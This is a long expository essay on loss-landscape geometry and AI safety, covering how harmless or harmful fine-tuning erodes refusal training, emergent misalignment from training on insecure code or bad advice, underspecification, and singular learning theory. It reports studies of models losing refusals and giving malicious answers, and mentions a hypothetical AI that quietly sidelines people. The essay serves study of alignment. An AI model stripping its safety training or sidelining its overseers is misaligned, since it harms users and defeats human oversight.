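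| Training time | x | y | Rise in safety loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.32 |

The drift grows with the square of training time and the loss grows with the square of the drift, so the loss follows a fourth-power law, and each doubling of training time multiplies it by 16. Safety can therefore look stable for a while and then fail quickly. Checking the first training step would not reveal the problem. Blocking all movement along y would prevent this in the example, but in a real model the sensitive directions may rotate as the weights change.

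The law holds only early in training and only if the initial overlap with the sensitive directions is almost zero. If there is some overlap, y moves in proportion to t from the start and the damage grows with t². The law also describes the loss on ideal answers, which the theory takes to be at a minimum. The refusal rate is not necessarily at its best point, and in Kaya's tests small weight changes could raise or lower it.

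Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under their conditions. But they didn't measure whether the slope turns towards the sensitive directions, because that calculation takes too much computation, and they didn't test the fourth-power curve in their main experiments. They did use gradients (slopes of the loss in every direction) from 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions held most of the curvature. One hundred gradients can't reveal more than 100 curved directions in any model, so the only informative part of this result is how unevenly the curvature is spread among those directions.

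They also calculated how far the weight changes from seven fine-tuning datasets overlapped with the curved directions. When training adjusted all the weights, the overlap mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the others. Under LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead, the overlap showed no clear relation to harm. Not all fine-tuning did damage. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems barely changed Llama 3.2 3B's score, from 1.11 to 1.10, but raised Qwen3 1.7B's from 1.24 to 3.63. The theory could explain that difference only through the part that nobody has measured.

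*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects safety training by discouraging fine-tuning from moving a model's weights in certain directions. It treats the difference between the weights of a chat model and its base model as a safe direction. Llama 2 7B stayed safe after large moves along this line, but quickly became less safe when moved in the directions of harmful fine-tuning, which were almost at right angles to it. The method therefore penalises movement at right angles to the line. After training on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, the model gave harmful replies to 4.0% of malicious requests, compared with 17.6% without the penalty, and was just as accurate on its new task. In a space of billions of dimensions, though, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one. The penalty therefore restrains nearly all movement, and some of its benefit may come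 from keeping the model close to where it started.

### Flatter models that still break

In September 2026, Guo and colleagues reported a result that appears to be the opposite of a sharp safety landscape. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until it complied with none of the harmful requests in their test. They then fine-tuned it on harmless Alpaca examples. In the table, ASAM is a training method that favors flat regions of the loss landscape.

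| Share of harmful requests complied with | Original chat model | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harmless fine-tuning | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| 100 examples, ASAM | 63.3% | 77.6% | 42.1% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 58.8% | 31.2% |

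The larger amount of safety training had cut the largest curvature for refusals about 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the middle layers became even flatter, but curvature in one matrix of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns recognition into refusal.

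"Sharp" and "flat" don't contradict each other here because the two papers make different comparisons. Springer and colleagues compare directions within one model, whereas Guo and colleagues compare a model before and after training. Curvature can fall everywhere and still be concentrated in a few directions. Guo and colleagues found this concentration for safety, where the strongest direction held 49% of the curvature they counted, compared with 27% for science questions.

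A more awkward problem is that the experiments don't measure the quantity in the theories. Both theories concern the true Fisher matrix, which averages over the answers the model would give, but both experiments average squared gradients on fixed target answers. For a single choice between refusing and complying, where the model refuses with probability r, the slope of the refusal loss with respect to the model's score for refusing has size 1 − r. The experiments' measure is therefore (1 − r)², while the true curvature is r(1 − r).

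| Probability of refusal | Squared slope | True curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.048 |
| 83.3% | 0.028 | 0.139 |

Raising r from 50% to 95% cuts the squared slope 100-fold but the true curvature only about fivefold. Lowering r to 83.3% then raises the squared slope 11.2-fold. Much of the reported flattening and re-sharpening could therefore reflect changes in the loss on refusals. But a change in r can't explain why the last layer sharpened while the middle layers flattened, because in this example it multiplies the squared slope in every layer by the same factor. The contrast between layers is therefore better evidence of a structural change than the 100-fold drop.

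Guo and colleagues support the late-layer account by copying the internal state after the last layer, at the first token of the reply, from the safe model into the damaged one. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But after the last layer, the model does almost nothing except convert that state into token scores, so copying it is nearly the same as copying the output. Their recovery experiments are more persuasive, because safety returned so easily that it probably had not been erased. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and starting the reply with an apology cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with more safety training.

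Flatness was a poor predictor of how firmly safety training would hold. The model with 10,000 safety examples had become far flatter by this measure, but 100 harmless examples still made it comply with most harmful requests. Searching for flat regions during fine-tuning helped only modestly in Llama. It helped much more in Qwen 2.5 7B, cutting compliance from 72.4% to 18.7% in the version with 256 safety examples. With 5,000 examples, however, compliance was back up to 52.1%.

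### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model to behave badly in one area can also make it behave badly in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a chat model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), reports the effect in three model families, in models as small as 0.5 billion weights, and after training a single very small LoRA adapter.

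Chen, Wei and colleagues examined the loss landscape of Qwen 2.5 7B. The safety basin, the region where the model remains safe, was much narrower along the direction of training on insecure code than along the direction of training on secure code. The basin for general knowledge was about equally wide in both directions. A model can therefore leave the safety basin while remaining just as capable. This geometric description doesn't explain why training on insecure code moves the model in a direction where the safety basin is narrow.

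*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing a broadly misaligned model with a narrowly misaligned one. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the problem to medicine. The model still gave misaligned answers to general questions when a sixth of the data was bad, and when the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

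They succeeded by adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model on non-medical questions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They could then compare the two solutions:

- The broad solution had a lower loss on the bad medical advice, even though only the narrow one had learned exactly that task.
- It reached this loss with a smaller change to the weights.
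- Its loss rose more slowly when they added noise to the trained weights.
- When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the broad one.

One hypothesis from discussion of the results is that the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not. If it assigns only 95% probability to a question being medical, it must hold back some probability from the bad answer, which adds about 0.05 nats of loss for that classification. A model that gives bad advice about everything avoids this extra loss.

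Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrow solution without adding a penalty by varying the learning rate schedule while training Qwen 2.5 32B on risky financial advice. No run combined an equal or lower training loss with clearly better general conduct, and the apparent exceptions shrank as they tested more answers. Across most of their models and datasets, broad misalignment increased as the loss on the bad data fell. They note that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

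The loss is informative here, but a lower loss is a bad sign. Stability is no more reassuring, because the solution that behaves badly everywhere withstands noise best. A flat basin shows that random changes won't easily dislodge a behaviour, whether it is good or bad.

The broad solution may not be permanent, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as much more brittle than earlier work implied. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. When the lengths were equalised, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

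### The same model with different weights

A standard objection to all measures of sharpness, raised by Laurent Dinh and colleagues in 2017, is that one can change a network's sharpness without changing anything the network does. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by b and then by a, so only the product ab affects the output, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights a = 1, b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 give identical outputs and a loss of zero. The largest curvature at such a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

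The same rescaling works in real language models such as Llama and Qwen, where one can multiply a certain matrix in a layer by 10 and divide the next by 10 without changing any output. In the last layer, this would make the curvature that Guo and colleagues measured for the second matrix 100 times as large.

One way to address this objection is to measure changes to the weights relative to their size, as Peng and colleagues did for whole layers. Changing both a and b by 10% has the same effect on the product in either version. But their method doesn't correct for rescaling individual units within a layer. Comparing checkpoints from one training run also avoids some of the problem, because applying the same rescaling to both leaves the ratio between their curvatures unchanged. Such a rescaling can therefore change a single curvature value but not the 11.2-fold rise.

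It is better to ask about a particular change in the weights, Δ, than about the sharpest direction. If F is the Fisher information matrix, ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates the KL divergence between the model before and after the change, which depends only on their outputs. Expressing the same model with different weights alters Δ and F in ways that cancel, but which directions count as sharp still depends on how the weights are written. The local learning coefficient, which measures how much room there is around a solution at nearly the same loss, is also unaffected by rescaling the weights in ways that leave the outputs unchanged.

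If the question is what further training will do, it can even be right for sharpness to depend on the weights. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is stable near a minimum only if the curvature is below 20, so it would settle at the first pair of weights but move away from the second. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) therefore defines sharpness both as the largest curvature and as the largest curvature after adjusting for how the training algorithm scales its steps.

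Even with these replies, a raw flatness score is unsuitable as a safety requirement. A developer could improve the score from 100 to 2 by rescaling the weights, without changing any of the model's answers.

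## Do models with equal loss work the same way inside?

Neural network training starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in random order, so two training runs produce different models. Their losses on held-out data are often almost equal. But the loss is an average over text like the test set, so it doesn't show whether the models behave alike on other inputs.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

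In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. If those models behave differently on other inputs, the behaviour the developer gets depends on chance.

To detect this, they trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then gave each copy a stress test, a set of inputs designed to check one behaviour.

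In one experiment, researchers pretrained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, and fine-tuned each copy in 20 separate runs to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. The resulting 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then stress-tested the models on sentences about people's jobs, like "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair". The rest of the sentence shows that "she" is the mechanic, but a model might rely on the stereotype that mechanics are men.

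For each profession, D'Amour and colleagues measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the model's answer. They then correlated these changes with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model unaffected by the stereotype would have a correlation of about zero. The correlations for the 100 models ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy on the ordinary test (rank correlation 0.08, 95% interval −0.13 to 0.28).

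Biased data can't fully explain such a spread. If a shortcut improves predictions on the training data, every good model will use it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining that classifier would probably reproduce the fault. The BERT models had the same training data and almost the same accuracy, yet some relied on the stereotype about twice as much as others, so high accuracy didn't require the heavier reliance.

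Calibration can be underspecified too. Two classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had nearly identical calibration on images from the four camera types used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type.

These models are small and old, and the spread could be narrower in current ones. Repeating the experiment on a leading model would mean paying for its pretraining several times. Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between repeated runs, which shows that newer models still differ after retraining but does not identify the inputs on which they differ.

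### A model of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north, east". The training data included no map of Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, but the map could in principle be inferred from the rides.

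One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes. All three seemed to have learned the map. The turn to which they assigned the highest probability was legal almost 100% of the time, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their internal state. For pairs of places that weren't in its training data, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

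Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show that a model can score highly for legal moves without having learned anything about the position. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes an illegal move only when it picks a full one. If the board has 1,000 rows, more than 99% of positions have no full column, so the program scores almost perfectly.

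Better tests look further ahead. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, any two different states of such a system have some sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. The sequence may be long, which is why a single move often fails to tell the states apart. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea:

- **Compression.** Two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The legal continuations are now identical, so the model should accept the same ones after either route. It "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The score is the share of cases in which the test finds no continuation that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other.
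- **Distinction.** Two routes lead to different situations. The score below is the share of continuations separating the two situations that also separate them for the model.

They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones, chosen at random.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
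| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first model's training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns changes at least one turn in roughly a third of routes that long. Its success rate fell by 30 points, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail.

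Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm added a false street only when no real street fit the route. The map from the random-route model had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they reconstructed another map from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one.

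However, the model with this incoherent map was the one that coped well with detours, completing 97% of its routes when half its turns were replaced. The two fragile models had trained only on efficient routes, in which no driver recovers from a wrong turn. Even a perfect predictor of such routes would give legal but inefficient turns almost no probability, so the two models' low distinction scores don't prove that they lacked a map. The results are still clear evidence of underspecification, because held-out efficient routes contain no detours, so loss on them can't show which model handles detours.

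Language models had similar trouble with logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them as equivalent only 21% of the time.

### The same test score from four kinds of training

In November 2025, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues at Microsoft Research returned to the random taxi routes in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, training models with four different objectives. One was ordinary next-token prediction. Two others, MTP and JTP, also train the model to predict tokens further ahead. The fourth, their own method NextLat, also trains the model to make its next internal state predictable from its current state and the next token. This rewards the model for summarising the route so far compactly.

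| Training objective | Most likely turn is legal | Compression | Effective rank | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 100% | 0.65 | 160 | 85% |
| MTP | 100% | 0.64 | 58 | 95% |
| JTP | 100% | 0.32 | 216 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 0.71 | 53 | 95% |

Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions a model's internal states occupy. NextLat's states were the most compact, and its reconstructed map had only scattered, mostly local errors.

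The legal-turn test couldn't separate these four models, and their ranking differs across the other measures. Compared with ordinary training, JTP did slightly better on detours with half the compression score, and MTP did much better with the same compression score. Effective rank tracked detour performance more closely than the compression score did, though four models are too few to establish a rule.

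Next-token training also did better in this study than in the original, where the model scored 0.50 on compression and completed 74% of routes at this rate of detours. Teoh and colleagues trained on the data six times instead of once, so some of the original model's incoherence may have come from too little training.

A perfect score for legal turns doesn't mean the losses were equal, since two models can both choose legal turns but give them different probabilities. The evidence that NextLat helps with ordinary language is also weak. In models with 1.3 billion weights, NextLat raised perplexity on web text from 10.52 to between 10.83 and 10.88, while average accuracy on benchmarks stayed within half a point of ordinary training.

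### When equal outputs fix the representation

The taxi-route tests use a model's behaviour to infer its internal organisation. Under strict conditions, mathematical results link the two more firmly, at least for the model's last step.

In that step, the model scores each token by f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the vector for the text so far and g(y) is the token's vector. These scores are called logits, and exponentials turn them into probabilities:

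p(y | x) = e^(f(x) · g(y)) ÷ Σ e^(f(x) · g(z)), where the sum runs over all tokens z

Doubling every text vector and halving every token vector leaves the probabilities unchanged. So does rotating or stretching all the text vectors in the same way and adjusting the token vectors to compensate. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier theorem about two models that give exactly the same probability to every token after every text. Their vectors can differ essentially only by such linear changes, provided that the two models' vectors have the same number of entries and that their text and token vectors vary in every direction.

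The proof is short. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)), where y₀ is any fixed reference token. If the models agree on all probabilities, they agree on all these numbers:

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

If the vectors have d entries, choosing d suitable tokens y gives a set of linear equations. Solving them expresses f(x) as a fixed matrix times f′(x).

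A linear map preserves anything that a linear probe can read. If a probe can tell from one model's final vectors whether a statement is true, another probe can do the same for the other model. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to vectors of different lengths that need not vary in every direction. The linear relation then covers only the part of each vector that affects the probabilities. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

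All of this concerns only the final vectors, which one network could compute by a general rule and another by looking up memorised cases. Whether outputs also determine the earlier layers is an open problem.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Real models never agree exactly, and a small disagreement in their outputs, as measured by KL divergence, doesn't imply a small difference in representation. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by constructing pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence where no linear map can match one model's text vectors to the other's.

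A small version of their construction has four tokens, whose vectors point in the four compass directions and have length ρ. Each text has one right token, and its vector has length 1 and points the same way as that token's. The second model swaps the positions of "dog" and "car" and moves the matching texts along with them:

| Direction | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| North | cat | cat |
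| East | dog | car |
| South | car | dog |
| West | truck | truck |

In the first model, the vectors for "cat" texts and "car" texts point in opposite directions. Any linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second model they are at right angles, so no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Yet both models give the right token exactly the same probability. They differ only in how they divide the small remainder among the wrong tokens, and that remainder shrinks as ρ grows:

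| ρ | Probability of the right token | KL divergence, nats | Squared distance between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.13 | 18 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.015 | 72 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.00007 | 288 |

Mean canonical correlation measures how well a linear map can match two sets of vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. It is 0.5 in every row because the text vectors never change. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats while this correlation never rose above 0.001.

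The same construction works for loss. If every input in a dataset has a single right answer, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still arrange the inputs so differently that no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they trained an image classifier twice and got test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One copy placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The correlation between the two arrangements was 0.55. However, the two models weren't close in KL divergence, and their vectors had only two entries, which left little room for a consistent arrangement. In other experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations.

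### Why logits succeed where KL divergence fails

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaces KL divergence with the distance between the two models' logits. One first shifts each model's logits so that they average zero for every text, then squares the difference for each token, adds up the squares and averages over texts. The result, D², does limit how different the representations can be:

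mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² ÷ (m × v)

Here m is the number of entries in the vectors. The logits vary in m directions, and v is their variance in the direction where they vary least. In the compass example, D² is 2ρ², m is 2 and v is ρ², so the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. If the logits differed by only a tenth as much, the bound would guarantee a correlation of at least 0.99.

Unlike logit distance, KL divergence weights each token by its probability. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, this adds only about 0.000006 nats to the divergence. But the token's logit, relative to those of likely tokens, differs by 6.9, and the logit distance includes that full difference. Each logit depends on the text vector's position relative to that token's vector, so agreement on all the logits determines the text vector.

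KL divergence can limit the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ:

D² ≤ 4 (ln τ)² ÷ τ × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/100,000. Even at that maximum, a divergence of 0.001 nats allows a D² of up to 53,000, so the limit has no practical value.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the consequences for distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher classified pictures of birds by species, and a linear probe could also recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's final vectors. Some students learned to match the teacher's species probabilities by minimising KL divergence, and others learned to match its logits by one of two methods.

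| | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Correlation with the teacher's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, logits (absolute differences) | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, logits (squared differences) | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would be right 3% of the time. The KL-trained student was the best at the task that an ordinary test measures, but it had lost nearly all of the information that the probe relied on. However, the logit-trained students ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence, so training hadn't fully minimized the KL-trained student's objective. Some of the gap may come from that incomplete training rather than from what KL divergence can measure.

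Nobody has yet run this comparison on language models. A teacher's logits for very improbable tokens may be mostly noise, which a student trained to match them would learn to copy.

Logit distance is still a black-box measure, because a model's full set of output probabilities determines its logits up to a constant. The information about the representation is in output probabilities so small that they barely affect the loss.

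### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more visual example of equal outputs and different internals. Each network in the example draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same structure but random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

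Each internal unit also has a value at every point of the picture, so its output can be drawn as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units controlled the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final output, and changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network represent a single concept, such as symmetry, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

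Comparing networks by their individual weights can mislead, because an orderly feature may be spread over many units. Kumar and colleagues therefore also moved the weights in random directions, and the difference between the two networks remained.

It is much less certain that the finding about skulls applies to language models. Training on one picture does little to make a network learn symmetry as a general principle, whereas a language model is trained on arithmetic, for instance, in a great many settings. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough examples might unify a fractured concept. Their evidence from language models consists mostly of inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Separate procedures for counting different things would explain this, but so would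 a single unreliable procedure that some words disturbed.

GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that better coverage of the training data could have hidden the fracture without repairing it. That is possible, so neither success nor failure on such questions can show whether the fracture remains. Finding out would require examining how the model does the addition.

### When an internal difference matters for safety

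The two skull networks give practically the same colour at every point in the picture, and they take no other inputs. Choosing the tidier network therefore makes no difference to anyone who only wants the picture. The choice matters if someone changes the weights, because the two networks then produce different pictures that nobody has checked. Developers change a language model's weights whenever they fine-tune or compress it.

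No one can check every input to a language model, even if its weights stay fixed. An internal difference matters for safety only if it changes what the model does on untested inputs, either now or after a later change to its weights. Such a difference can be deliberate, like a planted backdoor, or accidental, as in the taxi models that failed after one detour. Vafa and colleagues could easily expose that failure once they had thought of detours.

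Suppose two models have the same loss and pass the same safety tests, but in one unusual situation, one refuses dangerous requests and the other complies. If the tests don't include that situation, the developer can't tell from the loss or the test results which model is safer, and the choice between them may depend on the random seed.

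## Can mathematics predict which of several equally good solutions training will find?

When two solutions have equal loss, training that moves partly at random will probably find the one that a much wider range of weight settings produces. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, expresses this idea as a formula that compares solutions by their loss and by the range of we settings around them. Some safety researchers hope the theory will help predict how a model behaves in untested situations.

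### Room around a solution

In the earlier example with two weights a and b and a loss of ½(ab − 1)², every pair whose product is 1 has zero loss, so the best settings form a curve rather than a point. Real networks have many such redundancies. Their minima form valleys with many dimensions, which can cross each other or have corners. Statisticians call such models singular.

To measure the room around a solution, take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the solution's, and work out the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so a low λ means that many settings do nearly as well as the solution, and a high λ means that few do. Here are three cases with two weights, u and v:

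| Extra loss near the solution | Where it stays below ε | Area is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc | ε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | A strip | ε^½ | ½ |
| u⁴ | A wider strip | ε^¼ | ¼ |

The second case comes from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to λ, one in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and one in which it doesn't rise adds nothing. If the data determine all d weights of a model, λ is d/2. Curvature at the minimum is zero both for a fourth-power rise and for no rise, so λ can distinguish the two but sharpness can't.

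### When the simpler solution wins

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible weight setting. After n training examples, a setting's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(−n × loss), so settings that predicted the examples badly lose most of their probability.

A region's share is the total for all the settings in it. Around a solution, most of this total comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest, and they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two factors and taking minus the logarithm gives, apart from smaller terms,

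−ln(share of the region) ≈ n × loss + λ × ln n

The first term grows in proportion to the amount of data and the second much more slowly. With little data, a solution with a low λ can therefore have the larger share even if its loss is higher. Suppose that a simple, unwanted solution has a loss 0.001 nats higher than the intended one and a λ that is 50 lower:

| Training examples | Cost of the higher loss (0.001 × n) | Gain from the lower λ (50 × ln n) | Larger share |
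|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | Unwanted |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Unwanted |
| 650,000 | 650 | 669 | Unwanted |
| 700,000 | 700 | 673 | Intended |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | Intended |

The unwanted solution remains more likely while n ÷ ln n is below 50 ÷ 0.001, or 50,000, which holds up to about 670,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because the formula gives the logarithm of the odds. At 650,000 examples the odds are more than 200 million to one for the unwanted solution, and at 700,000 they are more than 500 billion to one against it. Nobody could forecast the switch that exactly, though, because the formula uses the loss on the actual training examples. If the gap between the two solutions' losses varies by about 0.1 nats from one example to the next, chance could easily move the switch by 90,000 examples.

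A solution with a rarer fault keeps its advantage for much longer. If the earlier fault occurred on one input in ten million, it would raise the average loss by 0.0000001 nats, and with the same difference in λ, the faulty solution would keep the larger share until there were about 12 billion examples. If the two losses are exactly equal, the solution with the lower λ keeps the larger share however much data there is.

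### Would a theory make alignment safer than tests can?

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about alignment on this competition. Most alignment methods, including fine-tuning and preference training, work by changing the training data. The data shape the loss landscape, which influences which computation the model learns, and that computation determines what the model does in new situations. Developers choose the data and test some of the behaviour, but they understand little of what happens in between.

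Human values have many exceptions and edge cases, so a model that follows them faithfully may need a higher λ than one that uses a shortcut giving the right answer on most training inputs. Even if the intended behaviour has the lowest loss, limited data can favour the shortcut. Training is then underspecified in practice, and tests that resemble the training data will barely distinguish the two solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the example of an AI that has learned that people make comparatively poor decisions, and so sidelines them without openly contradicting anyone. They conclude that alignment needs a theory of how data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour.

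The formula shows that data can favour an unwanted solution, but not that they usually do. That depends on whether unwanted solutions have a lower λ. The experiments on emergent misalignment offer some indirect evidence that they do, since the broadly misaligned solution was more stable. But that solution also had the lower loss, so simplicity alone doesn't explain why training favoured it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that alignment doesn't need such a theory, because machine learning reached its present abilities largely by trial and error and alignment methods could keep improving in the same way. They reply that engineers also developed the steam engine by tinkering, but accidents multiplied as they pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, and making them safe eventually required thermodynamics. This is a good reason to want a theory before AI systems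 operate far outside familiar conditions. It doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one, or rule out not using the systems under such conditions.

The other view is that the theory is worth having but out of reach, so effort should go into policy and guardrails for models in use. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond by pointing to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts and have found rich structure in large language models. They also recall that the interiors of stars once seemed inaccessible to science. They concede that we may never reach the degree of understanding that safety requires. The success of sparse autoencoders is only partly relevant, because finding structure in a trained model is easier than predicting from the data which structure will form.

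### How researchers estimate λ

Exact formulas for λ exist for only a few simple kinds of model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained weights w* and repeatedly take a small step downhill, add random noise and pull the weights back slightly towards w*. After many steps, they compute

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

where β controls the strength of the noise. In a direction with ordinary curvature, noise of this strength raises the loss by 1 ÷ (2nβ) on average, so the direction adds ½ to the estimate, as it should. If nβ is 300 and the sampled weights have an average loss 0.5 nats above that of w*, the estimate is 150.

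Such estimates don't always match the theory, even in small models. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained linear networks that compress 100 inputs into r internal units. In theory, λ should be 100r − ½r² for these networks. The measured values fit a curve of the same form, but with coefficients about 13% too small.

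For polynomials, the estimates were well below the expected value of about half the number of coefficients. A likely reason is that x^100 is almost zero for most inputs between −1 and 1, so its coefficient can change a lot with little effect on the loss and adds little to the estimate. If so, the estimate measures how constrained the weights are at the sampler's scale, rather than λ in the strict sense. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can agree on a restricted range of inputs, which would leave some coefficients free, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

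### Grokking as a move to a roomier valley

In grokking, a small network memorizes its training examples but does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly gets nearly all the new ones right. The memorized solution and the later one that works on new examples both have almost no training loss, so grokking is a natural test for the theory.

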